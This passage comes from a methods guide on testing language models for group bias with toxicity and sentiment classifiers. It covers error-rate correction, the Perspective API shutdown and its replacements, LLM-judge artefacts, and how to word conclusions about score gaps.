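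For toxicity, swapping the group mentioned in a sentence for another is usually more informative than masking it, because the sentence still attacks a recognisable group. But a swap can also change how toxic the sentence actually is, since a slur or stereotype may apply to one group and make no sense for another. The tester therefore still has to read the texts whose scores changed most.

Published sentences with known labels are a useful supplement, but there may be too few of them to show whether a classifier is biased. HateCheck has only 96 harmless templates that exist for all seven groups. If a classifier flagged none of the 96 for some group, its false positive rate for such sentences could still be as high as 3%. The difference between 1% and 4% in the example could therefore go unnoticed.

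### Measuring the errors and correcting them

If the earlier checks suggest a problem, people have to label a random sample of texts for each group, including texts that the classifier did not flag. Comparing their labels with the classifier's decisions gives s and f for each group. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) published a large set of online comments in which people had marked references to identity groups, in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Such a collection can reveal a classifier's weaknesses, but the classifier's error rates may be different on text from a language model.

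With s and f in hand, the tester can solve the equation for the flagged share:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.0258 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 2% for A and (0.0552 − 0.04) / 0.76 = 2% for B, so the false gap disappears.

The two groups need separate error rates. If the tester uses the average false positive rate of 2.5% for both, the corrected shares are 0.1% for A and 3.9% for B, and the gap grows from 2.9 to 3.8 points. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, found the same problem in real data. They used a classifier to count appeals to human values in party manifestos and news articles. Correcting both with shared error rates inflated the differences between them by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9, because the classifier made different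 errors in the two kinds of text.

The correction also requires many labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected share. In the notation used here it is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of texts the classifier scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and toxic texts that people labelled. Suppose the tester wants a 95% confidence interval of ±1 percentage point for each group and has scored so many texts that the first term is negligible. The uncertainty in f alone then calls for about 600 labelled harmless texts for A and 2,450 for B. With the uncertainty in s included, a random sample needs about 800 texts for A and 2,700 for B.

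These numbers are surprisingly high, because labeling about 750 random texts per group and counting the toxic ones would give the same precision without a classifier. When the false positive rate is higher than the true toxic rate, as it is for B, the corrected estimate can easily be less precise than an estimate from the labels alone.

A method called PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the labels. It starts from the share that people found toxic and adjusts it with the classifier's results:

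estimate = human share + λ × (flagged share of all texts − flagged share of labelled texts).

The weight λ depends on how well the classifier's decisions track the labels. Suppose people label 600 texts about B and find 14 toxic, or 2.33%, while the classifier flags 39 of the same 600, or 6.5%. The classifier flags 5.52% of all the texts about B, so the labelled sample probably contains slightly too many toxic texts. The best λ for B is about 0.29, which gives an estimate of 2.33 + 0.29 × (5.52 − 6.5) = 2.05%.

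These are the approximate numbers of labels needed for an interval of ±1 point in the example:

| Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 800 | 2,700 |
| Human labels alone | 750 | 750 |
| PPI++ | 390 | 590 |

The interval for the gap between the groups would be about ±1.4 points, which is narrow enough to show that the 2.94-point gap is false but too wide to detect a real difference of one point. Halving the interval takes four times as many labels.

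Yeste and Rosso's results also favour this approach. When they estimated error rates separately for nine languages, using 951 to 2,326 labelled sentences for each, the corrected differences were too noisy to be useful. A version of prediction-powered inference detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for uncorrected counts. It began to outperform the counts on these differences at about 22 labelled documents per language, which contained over 600 sentences on average.

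The Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the labelled texts contain a different share of toxic text from the texts under test, provided that s and f stay the same. In a simulation in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), its average bias stayed below 0.007 under such shifts, while the bias of an alternative method reached 0.14. A tester could therefore have people label a sample that deliberately over-represents toxic texts. Reusing error rates from another model's texts is riskier, because the classifier's error rates may vary with a model's style.

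The correction becomes unstable as s − f approaches zero and is undefined at zero. If s is 0.3 and f is 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the result by ten points. When toxicity is rare, a small error in f can produce an impossible result even with a good classifier. If the tester estimates f for B as 6% instead of 4%, the corrected share is −0.6%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. LLM judges marked two models' answers to biology questions, a comparison with the same structure as one between two groups. One model, Gemma 3 12B, was actually 4.8 points more accurate than the other. For one judge, s − f was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on the other model's. That judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind,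 with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model with its own error rates gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

Fiedler recommends reporting s and f with confidence intervals and making weaker claims when s − f is low or differs between the things compared. A bias test should therefore report the classifier's error rates for each group alongside the gap between groups. If the classifier performs poorly on either group, it is better to publish the share of outputs that human raters labelled toxic. That share is still only as fair as the raters, so raters judging text in a dialect should know which dialect they are reading.

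## Fixing the classifier's version and replacing Perspective API

Researchers can use human labels to correct for a classifier's errors, but the error rates they measure apply only to the version they checked. When a classifier's makers retrain it, the same texts can get different scores, so a score gap is a result for one language model and one version of one classifier.

For example, if a classifier update fixes a fault that had raised the scores of texts mentioning group A, the gap changes even though the language model hasn't. A tester comparing this year's scores with last year's might then think the language model had improved.

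### What unannounced updates did to published results

Perspective API has no public version number, and Jigsaw told users that it could not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) measured how much scores had changed on RealToxicityPrompts, the collection that Gehman and colleagues built with Perspective. The published scores dated from before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023, the average toxicity fell from 0.29 to 0.19, and the number of prompts above the 0.5 threshold fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe the second drop as 49%, but the counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way.

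They also rescored the texts behind HELM's toxicity ranking, which covered 37 language models. HELM had been running for only about six months, but its ranking already mixed scores from different versions of Perspective, because it did not rescore earlier models when it added new ones. Rescoring changed the share of toxic texts for 13 models, which led to 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models were nearly tied, so a small change in share could move a model several places. One Anthropic model dropped five places when its share rose from 9.3% to 9.5%.

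Mixing old and new scores can mislead even within a single study. Researchers often used the published labels to divide prompts into toxic and non-toxic, then scored the new continuations themselves. Many of the "toxic" prompts would no longer have been labeled toxic if rescored, which made the models look safer. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the models' measured toxicity rose, especially on toxic prompts.

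The study did not compare social groups. But the prompts that changed from toxic to non-toxic often contained words such as "black" and "white", so the updates could well have changed racial gaps as well as the general level of toxicity.

### The end of Perspective API

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, and after that nobody will be able to repeat a measurement made with it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI capabilities have evolved, there is less demand for a standalone tool, and the company is turning to new challenges. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

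Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers to find out how much research depended on Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it or used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 18 criticised it, and the rest used it to evaluate language models (61), measure online discussions (50) or filter training data (29).

To preserve some of Perspective API's results, Hartmann and colleagues used it to score 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and HateCheck, between May and August 2026. They released the scores for 5.9 million texts. Each record has six scores, the time of the query and an identifier, but not the text, which users must get from the original dataset. Hartmann and colleagues recommend these scores only as a fixed reference for comparisons with past results. New tests should use human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers with calibrated scores.

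They also warn against using the same tool to filter a model's training data and to evaluate the model. The tool's errors affect what the model learns, and evaluating the model with the same tool hides that effect. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training data with Perspective.

Filtering training data with the same classifier that later measures bias can conceal that bias. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 openly rude insults about group A and 1,000 coded insults about group B. The classifier detects 90% of the rude insults and 10% of the coded ones, so filtering leaves 100 insults about A and 900 about B. If the trained model reproduces them in those proportions, the classifier will flag 90% of the 100 and 10% of the 900, which is 90 for each group. The measurement will therefore show no difference between the groups, even though the model insults B nine times as often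 as A.

Someone testing a black-box model usually cannot find out which tools its developer used to filter the data. The practical protection is to score the texts with a second classifier from a different source, in case the first was one of those tools.

### What the replacements offer

None of the main candidates matches Perspective on every point:

| Tool | Fixed version | What it scores | Languages | Cost | Related to |
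|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes, if the tester saves the weights | Toxicity, as defined for Jigsaw's raters | English, or seven languages in one version | Free, runs locally | Perspective |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | A dated name, which OpenAI can retire | 13 categories, including hate and harassment | Many | Free, with rate limits | GPT-4o |
| Llama Guard 4 | Yes, if the tester saves the weights | 14 categories, including hate | English and seven others | Free weights, one GPU | Llama 4 |
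| ShieldGemma | Yes, if the tester saves the weights | Four categories, including hate and harassment | English | Free weights, three sizes | Gemma 2 |
| Commercial LLM judge | Until its maker withdraws it | Whatever the prompt defines | Depends on the model | Usually a fee for each text | Its maker's other models |

A tester who keeps a copy of a classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the same classifier for years. The name alone doesn't identify the classifier. Hanu and Thewlis record in *Detoxify* that they replaced the weights of the "unbiased" and multilingual versions in 2021 without changing the names. The current software package is under 15 kilobytes, so the weights must come as a separate download, and the tester should save both. Unitary also warns that the copies on Hugging Face give different results from the Detoxify library.

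OpenAI's endpoint is harder to fix to one version. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind it and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. OpenAI's reference page, *Moderations*, lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, although Hartmann and colleagues criticise the endpoint for offering only "omni-moderation-latest", a name under which the model may change. A tester should use the dated name and check that it works, because the same page still lists two older models, including "text-moderation-stable", that OpenAI shut down in October 2025, according to its *Deprecations* page.

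Commercial LLM judges can also be withdrawn. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the end of GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. *TriEval* (2026), a set of automated tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, uses an LLM judge because Perspective can change between versions. An LLM judge avoids this problem only if it stays the same, so an open-weight judge with a saved prompt is a better choice for a long series of measurements.

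The definitions differ more than the category names suggest. Detoxify comes closest to Perspective, because its training labels follow Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. None of the other tools' standard categories is called toxicity, and their definitions of hate vary. The guideline in Google's *ShieldGemma* lists age, so in the example of the two neighbours, an insult about old people could count as hate. OpenAI's definition doesn't list age and puts attacks on unprotected groups under harassment. The definition in Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* also leaves out age, and none of Meta's categories covers ordinary harassment. Switching tools could therefore make an age gap appear or disappear.

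With some tools, the tester can write the definition that the classifier applies. ShieldGemma takes its guideline from the prompt, but Google warns that the model is highly sensitive to the prompt's wording. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, described in *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), is a similar open-weight model. The exact prompt is then part of the instrument, and changing one sentence creates a new version.

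The language being tested rules out some replacements. Perspective supports 18 languages, including German, while Detoxify's multilingual version covers only English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian. Llama Guard 4 covers German, but in Meta's own tests it detected 69% of violations in English and only 43% in the seven other languages, averaged over its categories.

Llama Guard's false positive rate in English was 11%. If that rate held for a model that writes hateful text 2% of the time, Llama Guard would flag about 12% of the texts (0.69 × 2% + 0.11 × 98%), and nearly nine out of ten flags would be wrong. Meta's test texts were probably harder to classify than ordinary replies, so the false positive rate on ordinary replies may be much lower, but a tester should measure it before relying on the tool.

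Llama Guard labels a text "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories that an unsafe text violates. *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the documentation of an earlier version, recommends using the probability of the first token as a numerical score for the probability that the text is unsafe. The tester can then choose a threshold.

Speed and running costs matter when a test has tens of thousands of texts. Detoxify uses small networks that run on an ordinary computer. Guard models need far more computing power, and OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* says that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive at scale. It also says that a classifier built for a single purpose may do better on complex risks.

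Finally, the tool should be independent of the model under test. OpenAI built its moderation model on GPT-4o (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*), so its moderation endpoint is a poor choice for testing GPT-4o. ShieldGemma would have been equally unsuitable for Tenorio and colleagues' study, in which one of the three models was Gemma 2. The same problem arises if a company uses OpenAI's endpoint to block harmful replies, because a tester who scores the remaining replies with that endpoint will find almost nothing.

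A saved copy of Detoxify is probably the best main replacement for Perspective in a toxicity series, if it supports the language. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's labels, so the tester should also use an open-weight LLM judge from a different source and have people label a sample.

### What changes when an LLM judge takes over

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's comparison, LLM judges agreed with people about toxicity more than Perspective and Detoxify did. But better agreement does not guarantee that a judge will find the same differences between kinds of text. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) showed this with 1.25 million news comments that people had labelled.

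Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of harmless comments that did not contain "you" or a related word, such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, judged against the majority of the others, the figures were 6% and 10%. All seven LLMs in the study flagged harmless comments more often when the comments contained "you".

This error reversed a finding about online discussions. Researchers had used Perspective to study whether conversations become more toxic as people reply to one another. The share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies according to the human labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Replies deeper in a discussion address someone more often, so Haiku flagged more of them. Detoxify, used in place of Perspective, showed almost no trend.

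To test the cause, Yue and Vance took a 5% sample of the comments and changed "you" to "they" wherever it appeared. This removed two-thirds of the false rise. Other features of comments that address someone may explain part of the rest.

Haiku's overall agreement with people did not reveal the fault. When it rated comments from 0 to 100, it agreed with the human labels slightly better than Google's Gemma did. Yet toxicity rose with depth under Haiku and fell under both Gemma and the human labels. Correcting Haiku's labels with a single set of error rates more than doubled the false rise, for the same reason that shared error rates can enlarge a false gap between groups.

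A bias test could go wrong in the same way if the tested model addressed the reader more often in texts about one group. Suppose 40% of the harmless texts about group A and 10% of those about group B contain at least four uses of "you", and the rest contain none. At its error rates on news comments, Haiku would wrongly flag 0.4 × 51% + 0.6 × 12% = 27.6% of A's texts and 15.9% of B's. Yue and Vance did not find this error in conversations between people and chatbots, so it may not affect ordinary chat replies. The risk is greater in tests that ask the model for social media posts or online comments.

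### Changing tools in a running series

Many testers repeat the same test every few months to see whether a gap is shrinking. If they change classifiers between two rounds, they cannot tell whether a change in the scores comes from the language model or the classifier. To separate the two, they need at least one set of texts that both classifiers have scored.

The tester should choose this archived set from the model's own continuations, with enough texts about every group, and save the texts with their prompts. The tester then scores the whole set with both tools and keeps the raw scores, the dates, the thresholds and the exact versions. The Perspective scoring has to be done by 31 December. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the free limit as one query per second, so scoring 10,000 texts takes just under three hours.

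The following invented results show why the overlap matters:

| Texts | Tool | Toxic, group A | Toxic, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Old | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 point |
| November 2026 | New | 3.0% | 5.5% | 2.5 points |
| March 2027 | New | 2.8% | 5.0% | 2.2 points |

The new tool's results show that the gap fell slightly between November and March, from 2.5 to 2.2 points. Comparing the old tool's November result with the new tool's March result would make the gap appear to have more than doubled, from 1.0 to 2.2. The break in the series is 1.5 points, the difference between the two tools' results on the November texts.

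The tester should report the break with a confidence interval. Because both tools score the same texts, only the texts on which they disagree add to the uncertainty. Let d be the share of a group's texts on which the tools disagree, and c the difference between the shares they flag. With n independent texts per group, the standard error of the break is

√((d_A − c_A² + d_B − c_B²) / n).

If the tools disagree on 2% of A's texts and 3.5% of B's, the standard error with 5,000 texts per group is about 0.33 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the break runs from about 0.9 to 2.1 points. If each prompt has several continuations, the tester should resample whole prompts instead.

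There is no single correct way to use the break to convert later results to the old scale. Subtracting 1.5 points from the March gap gives 0.7, while multiplying it by 1.0/2.5, the ratio of the two November gaps, gives 0.88. Both methods assume that the tools will differ on future texts as they did in November, which may stop being true when the language model's style changes. The old and new results should therefore stay in separate series, with both gaps shown for the archived set.

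If the tester has kept the texts from every earlier round, a better solution is to score them all with the new tool, which produces a complete series from one instrument. The old scores remain useful as a record of what the tester originally reported. If the earlier texts are lost, the new series has to start with the archived set.

A tester who never had access to Perspective can use Hartmann and colleagues' released scores for the comparison, after retrieving the original texts. But many of those texts are comments people wrote online, so the break in scores may be different for a language model's continuations.

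The archived set is also useful after the change. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks such as HELM rescore a control set whenever they add a model, and rescore all earlier models if the control set's scores change. A saved copy of Detoxify should give practically the same scores each time, but an LLM judge's labels may vary even without an update. When Yue and Vance had Haiku relabel about 60,000 comments, 2.4% of its flags changed. The tester should therefore run a judge on the control set several times at the start to learn how much its results normally vary. A later change well outside that range suggests that the judge has changed, and the tester should rescore the earlier texts before comparing them with new ones.

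## What a score gap says about harm in use

Suppose a tester has checked the classifier, kept its version fixed and still finds that a model's texts about one group score lower. Showing that the model is prejudiced, or that it harms the group, would require evidence beyond the scores.

| Claim | Evidence needed beyond the claim above |
|---|---|
| The texts differ in score | Enough texts to rule out chance |
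| The model treats the groups differently | A gap that the classifier did not create and that exceeds the effect of a harmless rewording, plus readers who find a difference in what the texts say |
| The difference harms people | Observations of the people who read the texts or whom the texts describe, and of what happens to them as a result |

All three claims are about a model and its effects, not about what the groups themselves are like. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), which had models respond to news headlines in the role of people of different races, warns against citing its results as evidence about real demographic groups.

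### When a real gap is not prejudice

Negative words in a text about a group may describe what other people did to it. In an invented example, a tester asks a model for one sentence about a town's Chinese community in the 1880s and one about its Welsh community. The model writes "A mob burned their homes and drove them out, and nobody was punished" about the first and "They founded a choir that still sings today" about the second. The first sentence would get a much lower sentiment score, though it reflects badly only on the attackers. If the attack really happened, leaving it out would close the gap but make the account less accurate.

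Sympathy can also lower a sentiment score. Suppose a 28-year-old and a 58-year-old each write that an employer has turned them down again. The model tells the younger user, "Great opportunities take time, so keep going!" It tells the older one, "I'm sorry. Rejection is painful, and age discrimination is unfair and exhausting." The second reply contains more negative words, but many people would find it kinder. It could still be a problem if the model assumes discrimination without evidence or gives practical advice only to the younger user, but a sentiment score can't detect either.

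Readers can separate these cases by noting whether the negative words in each low-scoring text describe the person's character, an event, or other people's behaviour. If the gap comes almost entirely from events and other people's behaviour, it is weak evidence of prejudice. The tester should still count how often each topic appears, because a model that mentions one group only as victims gives a narrow picture of it even if every sentence is true and sympathetic.

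### When equal scores hide different treatment

Equal scores do not prove that a model is fair. A model could always write sentences like "He is a brilliant surgeon, and his colleagues admire him" about men and "She is a wonderful nurse, and her patients adore her" about women. Both sentences are warm, so the model could have no sentiment gap even though it assigns jobs by gender stereotype.

In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Brignac and colleagues found this pattern in real texts. They asked four models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for 200-word descriptions of people. Some prompts gave only a first name, and others stated the person's gender, race or generation. When prompts gave only a name, most differences in sentiment were small. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o mini's median score was 0.14 for women's names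 and 0.11 for men's.

A gap of 0.03 is small on that scale, but the scores within each group had a standard deviation of only 0.04. If they followed a bell curve, a random text about a woman would outscore a random text about a man about 70% of the time. With 100 names per gender and five texts per name, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each name's five texts counted as one, the gap would be about four times its standard error. The difference is therefore consistent, though probably too slight for a reader to notice in any one text.

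The occupations in the same texts differed far more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described 95% of people with men's names as engineers, compared with 22% of those with women's names, although the sentiment scores for the two groups were similar. When the prompts stated a race, GPT-4o mini described 92% of Asian people as software engineers and 64% of Black people as community organisers. None of its 50 texts about Black people described a software engineer. The median sentiment was 0.11 for Asian people and 0.14 for Black people, so a tester who looked only at sentiment would have seen a small advantage for Black people and missed the stereotype.

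### What a result of zero can show

In *TriEval*, all four models had a bias rate of 0.0%. Claude Haiku, one of the four, was also the judge. It compared the replies to pairs of prompts and flagged a pair if the sentiment or professionalism was noticeably different for one group.

One pair of prompts concerned the leadership qualities of a male and a female CEO. Llama 3 8B described the man as confident and decisive and the woman as empathetic and collaborative. Mistral 7B and Claude Haiku drew similar contrasts, while Gemma 2 9B gave nearly identical answers. The judge flagged none of these responses because both descriptions in each pair were positive and professional. The paper acknowledges that the contrast reflects a common stereotype and that a rate of 0% does not prove a lack of bias.

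The sample was also small, though the paper gives its size as 30 pairs in one place and five in another. If 9.5% of a model's pairs deserved a flag, a sample of 30 would still produce no flags about one time in 20. With five pairs, the same would be true even if 45% deserved one. More pairs would reduce this uncertainty but would not help the judge detect stereotypes that its instructions do not cover.

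When every model gets the lowest possible score, the test can rule out only frequent and obvious cases of what it looks for, such as praise for male CEOs and contempt for female ones. It also cannot rank the models. *TriEval* ranked four models by toxicity, although all four refused every request for abuse. Their average scores ranged from 0.050 to 0.085. The scoring program gave 0.05 to any reply that contained a listed refusal phrase, so the ranking reflects how the models worded their refusals.

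When a judge flags none of the models' replies, a tester can check whether it would catch a fault by adding replies known to have one. For example, the tester could write 20 pairs in which the man's description is about competence and the woman's is about warmth, and mix them in with the real replies. If the judge flags none of the 20, its 0% for the models is not evidence that they avoid this stereotype.

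### Whether standard tests predict realistic use

Even a test that detects bias may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary tasks. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, ACL 2025) examined this for gender and occupation. Its standard test gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compared the probabilities of male and female next words. The paper used 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female ones.

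For comparison, they had models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have each occupation, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. They classed each text as male or female according to most of its pronouns. For occupation o, let mₒ and fₒ be the male and female shares, and let sₒ and aₒ be the shares that match and contradict the stereotype. Averaged over all occupations, the three measures are

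neutrality = mean of |mₒ − fₒ|

skew = mean of (mₒ − fₒ)

stereotype = mean of (sₒ − aₒ).

Suppose the nurse is male in 20% of a model's stories about nurses, and the carpenter is male in 90% of its stories about carpenters. The differences mₒ − fₒ are −0.6 and 0.8, so neutrality is 0.7, skew is 0.1 and stereotype is 0.7. Skew is low despite the strong stereotype because the two differences have opposite signs and mostly cancel out.

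Comparing the standard test with three realistic tasks on three measures gave nine rank correlations. They ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12, and none was significant. Scores on the realistic tasks did not predict one another well either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories would not necessarily write balanced language exercises.

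This evidence is weaker than it may sound. Lum and colleagues tested nine models, but two did not return the probabilities that the standard test needs. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The model with the best score on the standard test was never the least biased on the matching realistic measure, but picking models at random would give the same result about a quarter of the time.

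The study also used measures based on word probabilities and pronoun counts rather than a sentiment or toxicity classifier, so it does not show that classifier scores fail to predict behaviour in real use. But it gives testers a reason not to assume that the scores predict it, and it supports Bouchard's advice to take prompts from the actual application. Lum and colleagues say that they did not validate their tasks as realistic. They also did not measure effects on people.

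### Audits that combine sentiment with wording and content

Several audits from 2026 measure other properties of a text alongside its sentiment. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) told five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about a decision such as a rejected job application and asked them to explain it. There were 80 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair differed only in the person's apparent group. Veldanda compared the explanations' VADER sentiment scores, length, hedging words such as "might", reading difficulty and number of distinct reasons.

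In the sentiment results, the first claim in the table is easily mistaken for the second. The average absolute difference within a pair was 0.364, and Veldanda reports a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷. But absolute differences do not show which group scored higher, and chance alone keeps their average above zero. Any 400 pairs of texts with no tied scores would give a p-value near 10⁻⁶⁷ in Veldanda's test, even if both texts in each pair were about the same group. The signed differences between groups were only 0.01 to 0.04.

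Some signed differences in content were larger. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians and were 14 words shorter. These figures come from only eight prompt templates, so they justify a larger test but are not a firm result.

The audits so far mostly concern how a model describes people, but a model can also treat its users differently. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice, using 30 requests and eight user descriptions that varied by age, gender and nationality. Neither model refused any request. Llama's replies to older immigrant women scored 0.20 lower on VADER than its replies to younger immigrant men (p = 0.047), and GPT-4 hedged more with younger US-born men than with older US-born women (p = 0.012).

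Amiri-Margavi and colleagues made 224 comparisons (28 pairs of user descriptions, four measures and two models), so about 11 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. They did not correct for this, and they describe their findings as hypotheses for others to test.

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (*Beyond Third-Person Audits*, 2026) gave three models requests in Spanish that began with the user's name. The names suggested a gender and, in most cases, high or low social status in Chile. Across nine kinds of task, most differences were small. But when GPT-4o mini gave employment advice, the sentiment of its replies was 0.48 standard deviations more positive for users with high-status names, and an LLM judge rated those replies 0.26 standard deviations more helpful. The replies to users with low-status names contained more hedging.

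This is better evidence of different treatment than a sentiment gap alone, because several measures show differences in the same direction. But the direction depended on the model. Qwen-2.5 wrote more positively to users with low-status names, and the newer Qwen-3.6-27B showed no significant difference in sentiment or hedging. The helpfulness ratings are also uncertain, because the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.42.

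Sentiment can miss a difference in wording altogether. In Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote messages about energy policy for particular groups. One measure compared words of certainty, such as "will" and "must", with hedges:

certainty = (certain words − hedges) / (certain words + hedges).

All three models wrote with more certainty to men than to women. GPT-4o's average certainty score was −0.06 for men and −0.19 for women. A broader index of persuasive language, which included this measure, barely correlated with VADER scores, so a sentiment test would probably not have found the difference.

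None of these audits shows harm to people. Islam states that the study did not measure changes in beliefs or behaviour, and the others also analysed only texts. To test whether less helpful employment advice costs anyone money, researchers could randomly give job seekers the advice that a model wrote for one group or the other, then compare the pay the job seekers ask for. Random assignment matters because the groups may differ in pay for other reasons. Detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation would take about 250 people for each version of the advice. Researchers would also need to know how many people use the model for employment advice.

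The results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026 either, because none of these audits tested GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.

### What a report should contain

A reader needs enough information to repeat the test and to judge which claim it supports. A good report gives:

- the model's exact version, the dates of the test, the settings and the full prompts
- the number of prompt pairs and of continuations per prompt, with each group's refusal rate
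- each classifier's version and threshold, and whether it scored the prompt or a masked text
- each group's score as well as the gap, with a confidence interval and the results from every tool
- the classifier's error rates for each group, with any correction
- the effect of a harmless rewording, for comparison
- the comparisons the tester planned in advance, and the number of others the tester tried
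- what readers found in a random sample of texts, with typical examples and not only the worst ones
- the uses and effects on people that the test did not cover.

The following invented example shows how much the wording of a conclusion matters. A tester uses 400 pairs of prompts to ask a model for reference letters for bookkeepers aged 30 and 60, and collects five letters per prompt. The model never refuses.

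| Invented result | Aged 30 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean sentiment, VADER | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Mean sentiment, LLM judge on the same scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Letters that question the person's ability, out of 100 read | 6 | 17 |

The 95% confidence interval for the VADER gap is 0.04 to 0.08. Swapping the ages in the finished letters changes the VADER scores by only 0.01, and so does a harmless rewording of the prompts. The readers did not know the ages.

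This conclusion claims too much:

> The model discriminates against older workers. It is 12% more negative about them, which will cost them jobs.

The test covered one kind of letter and one occupation, not older workers in general. The 12% comes from dividing 0.06 by 0.52, a ratio that has no clear meaning on a scale from −1 to 1. The claim about jobs is a guess, because nobody observed an employer reading the letters.

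The same numbers support this one:

> In reference letters for bookkeepers, this version of the model wrote less positively about applicants aged 60 than about applicants aged 30. The sentiment gap was 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.08), and a second tool found a gap of 0.05. Readers who did not know the ages found doubts about ability in 17 of 100 letters for the older applicants and 6 of 100 for the younger ones. These results are evidence that the model treats the two ages differently in this task. The test did not cover other occupations or measure whether the letters affect hiring.
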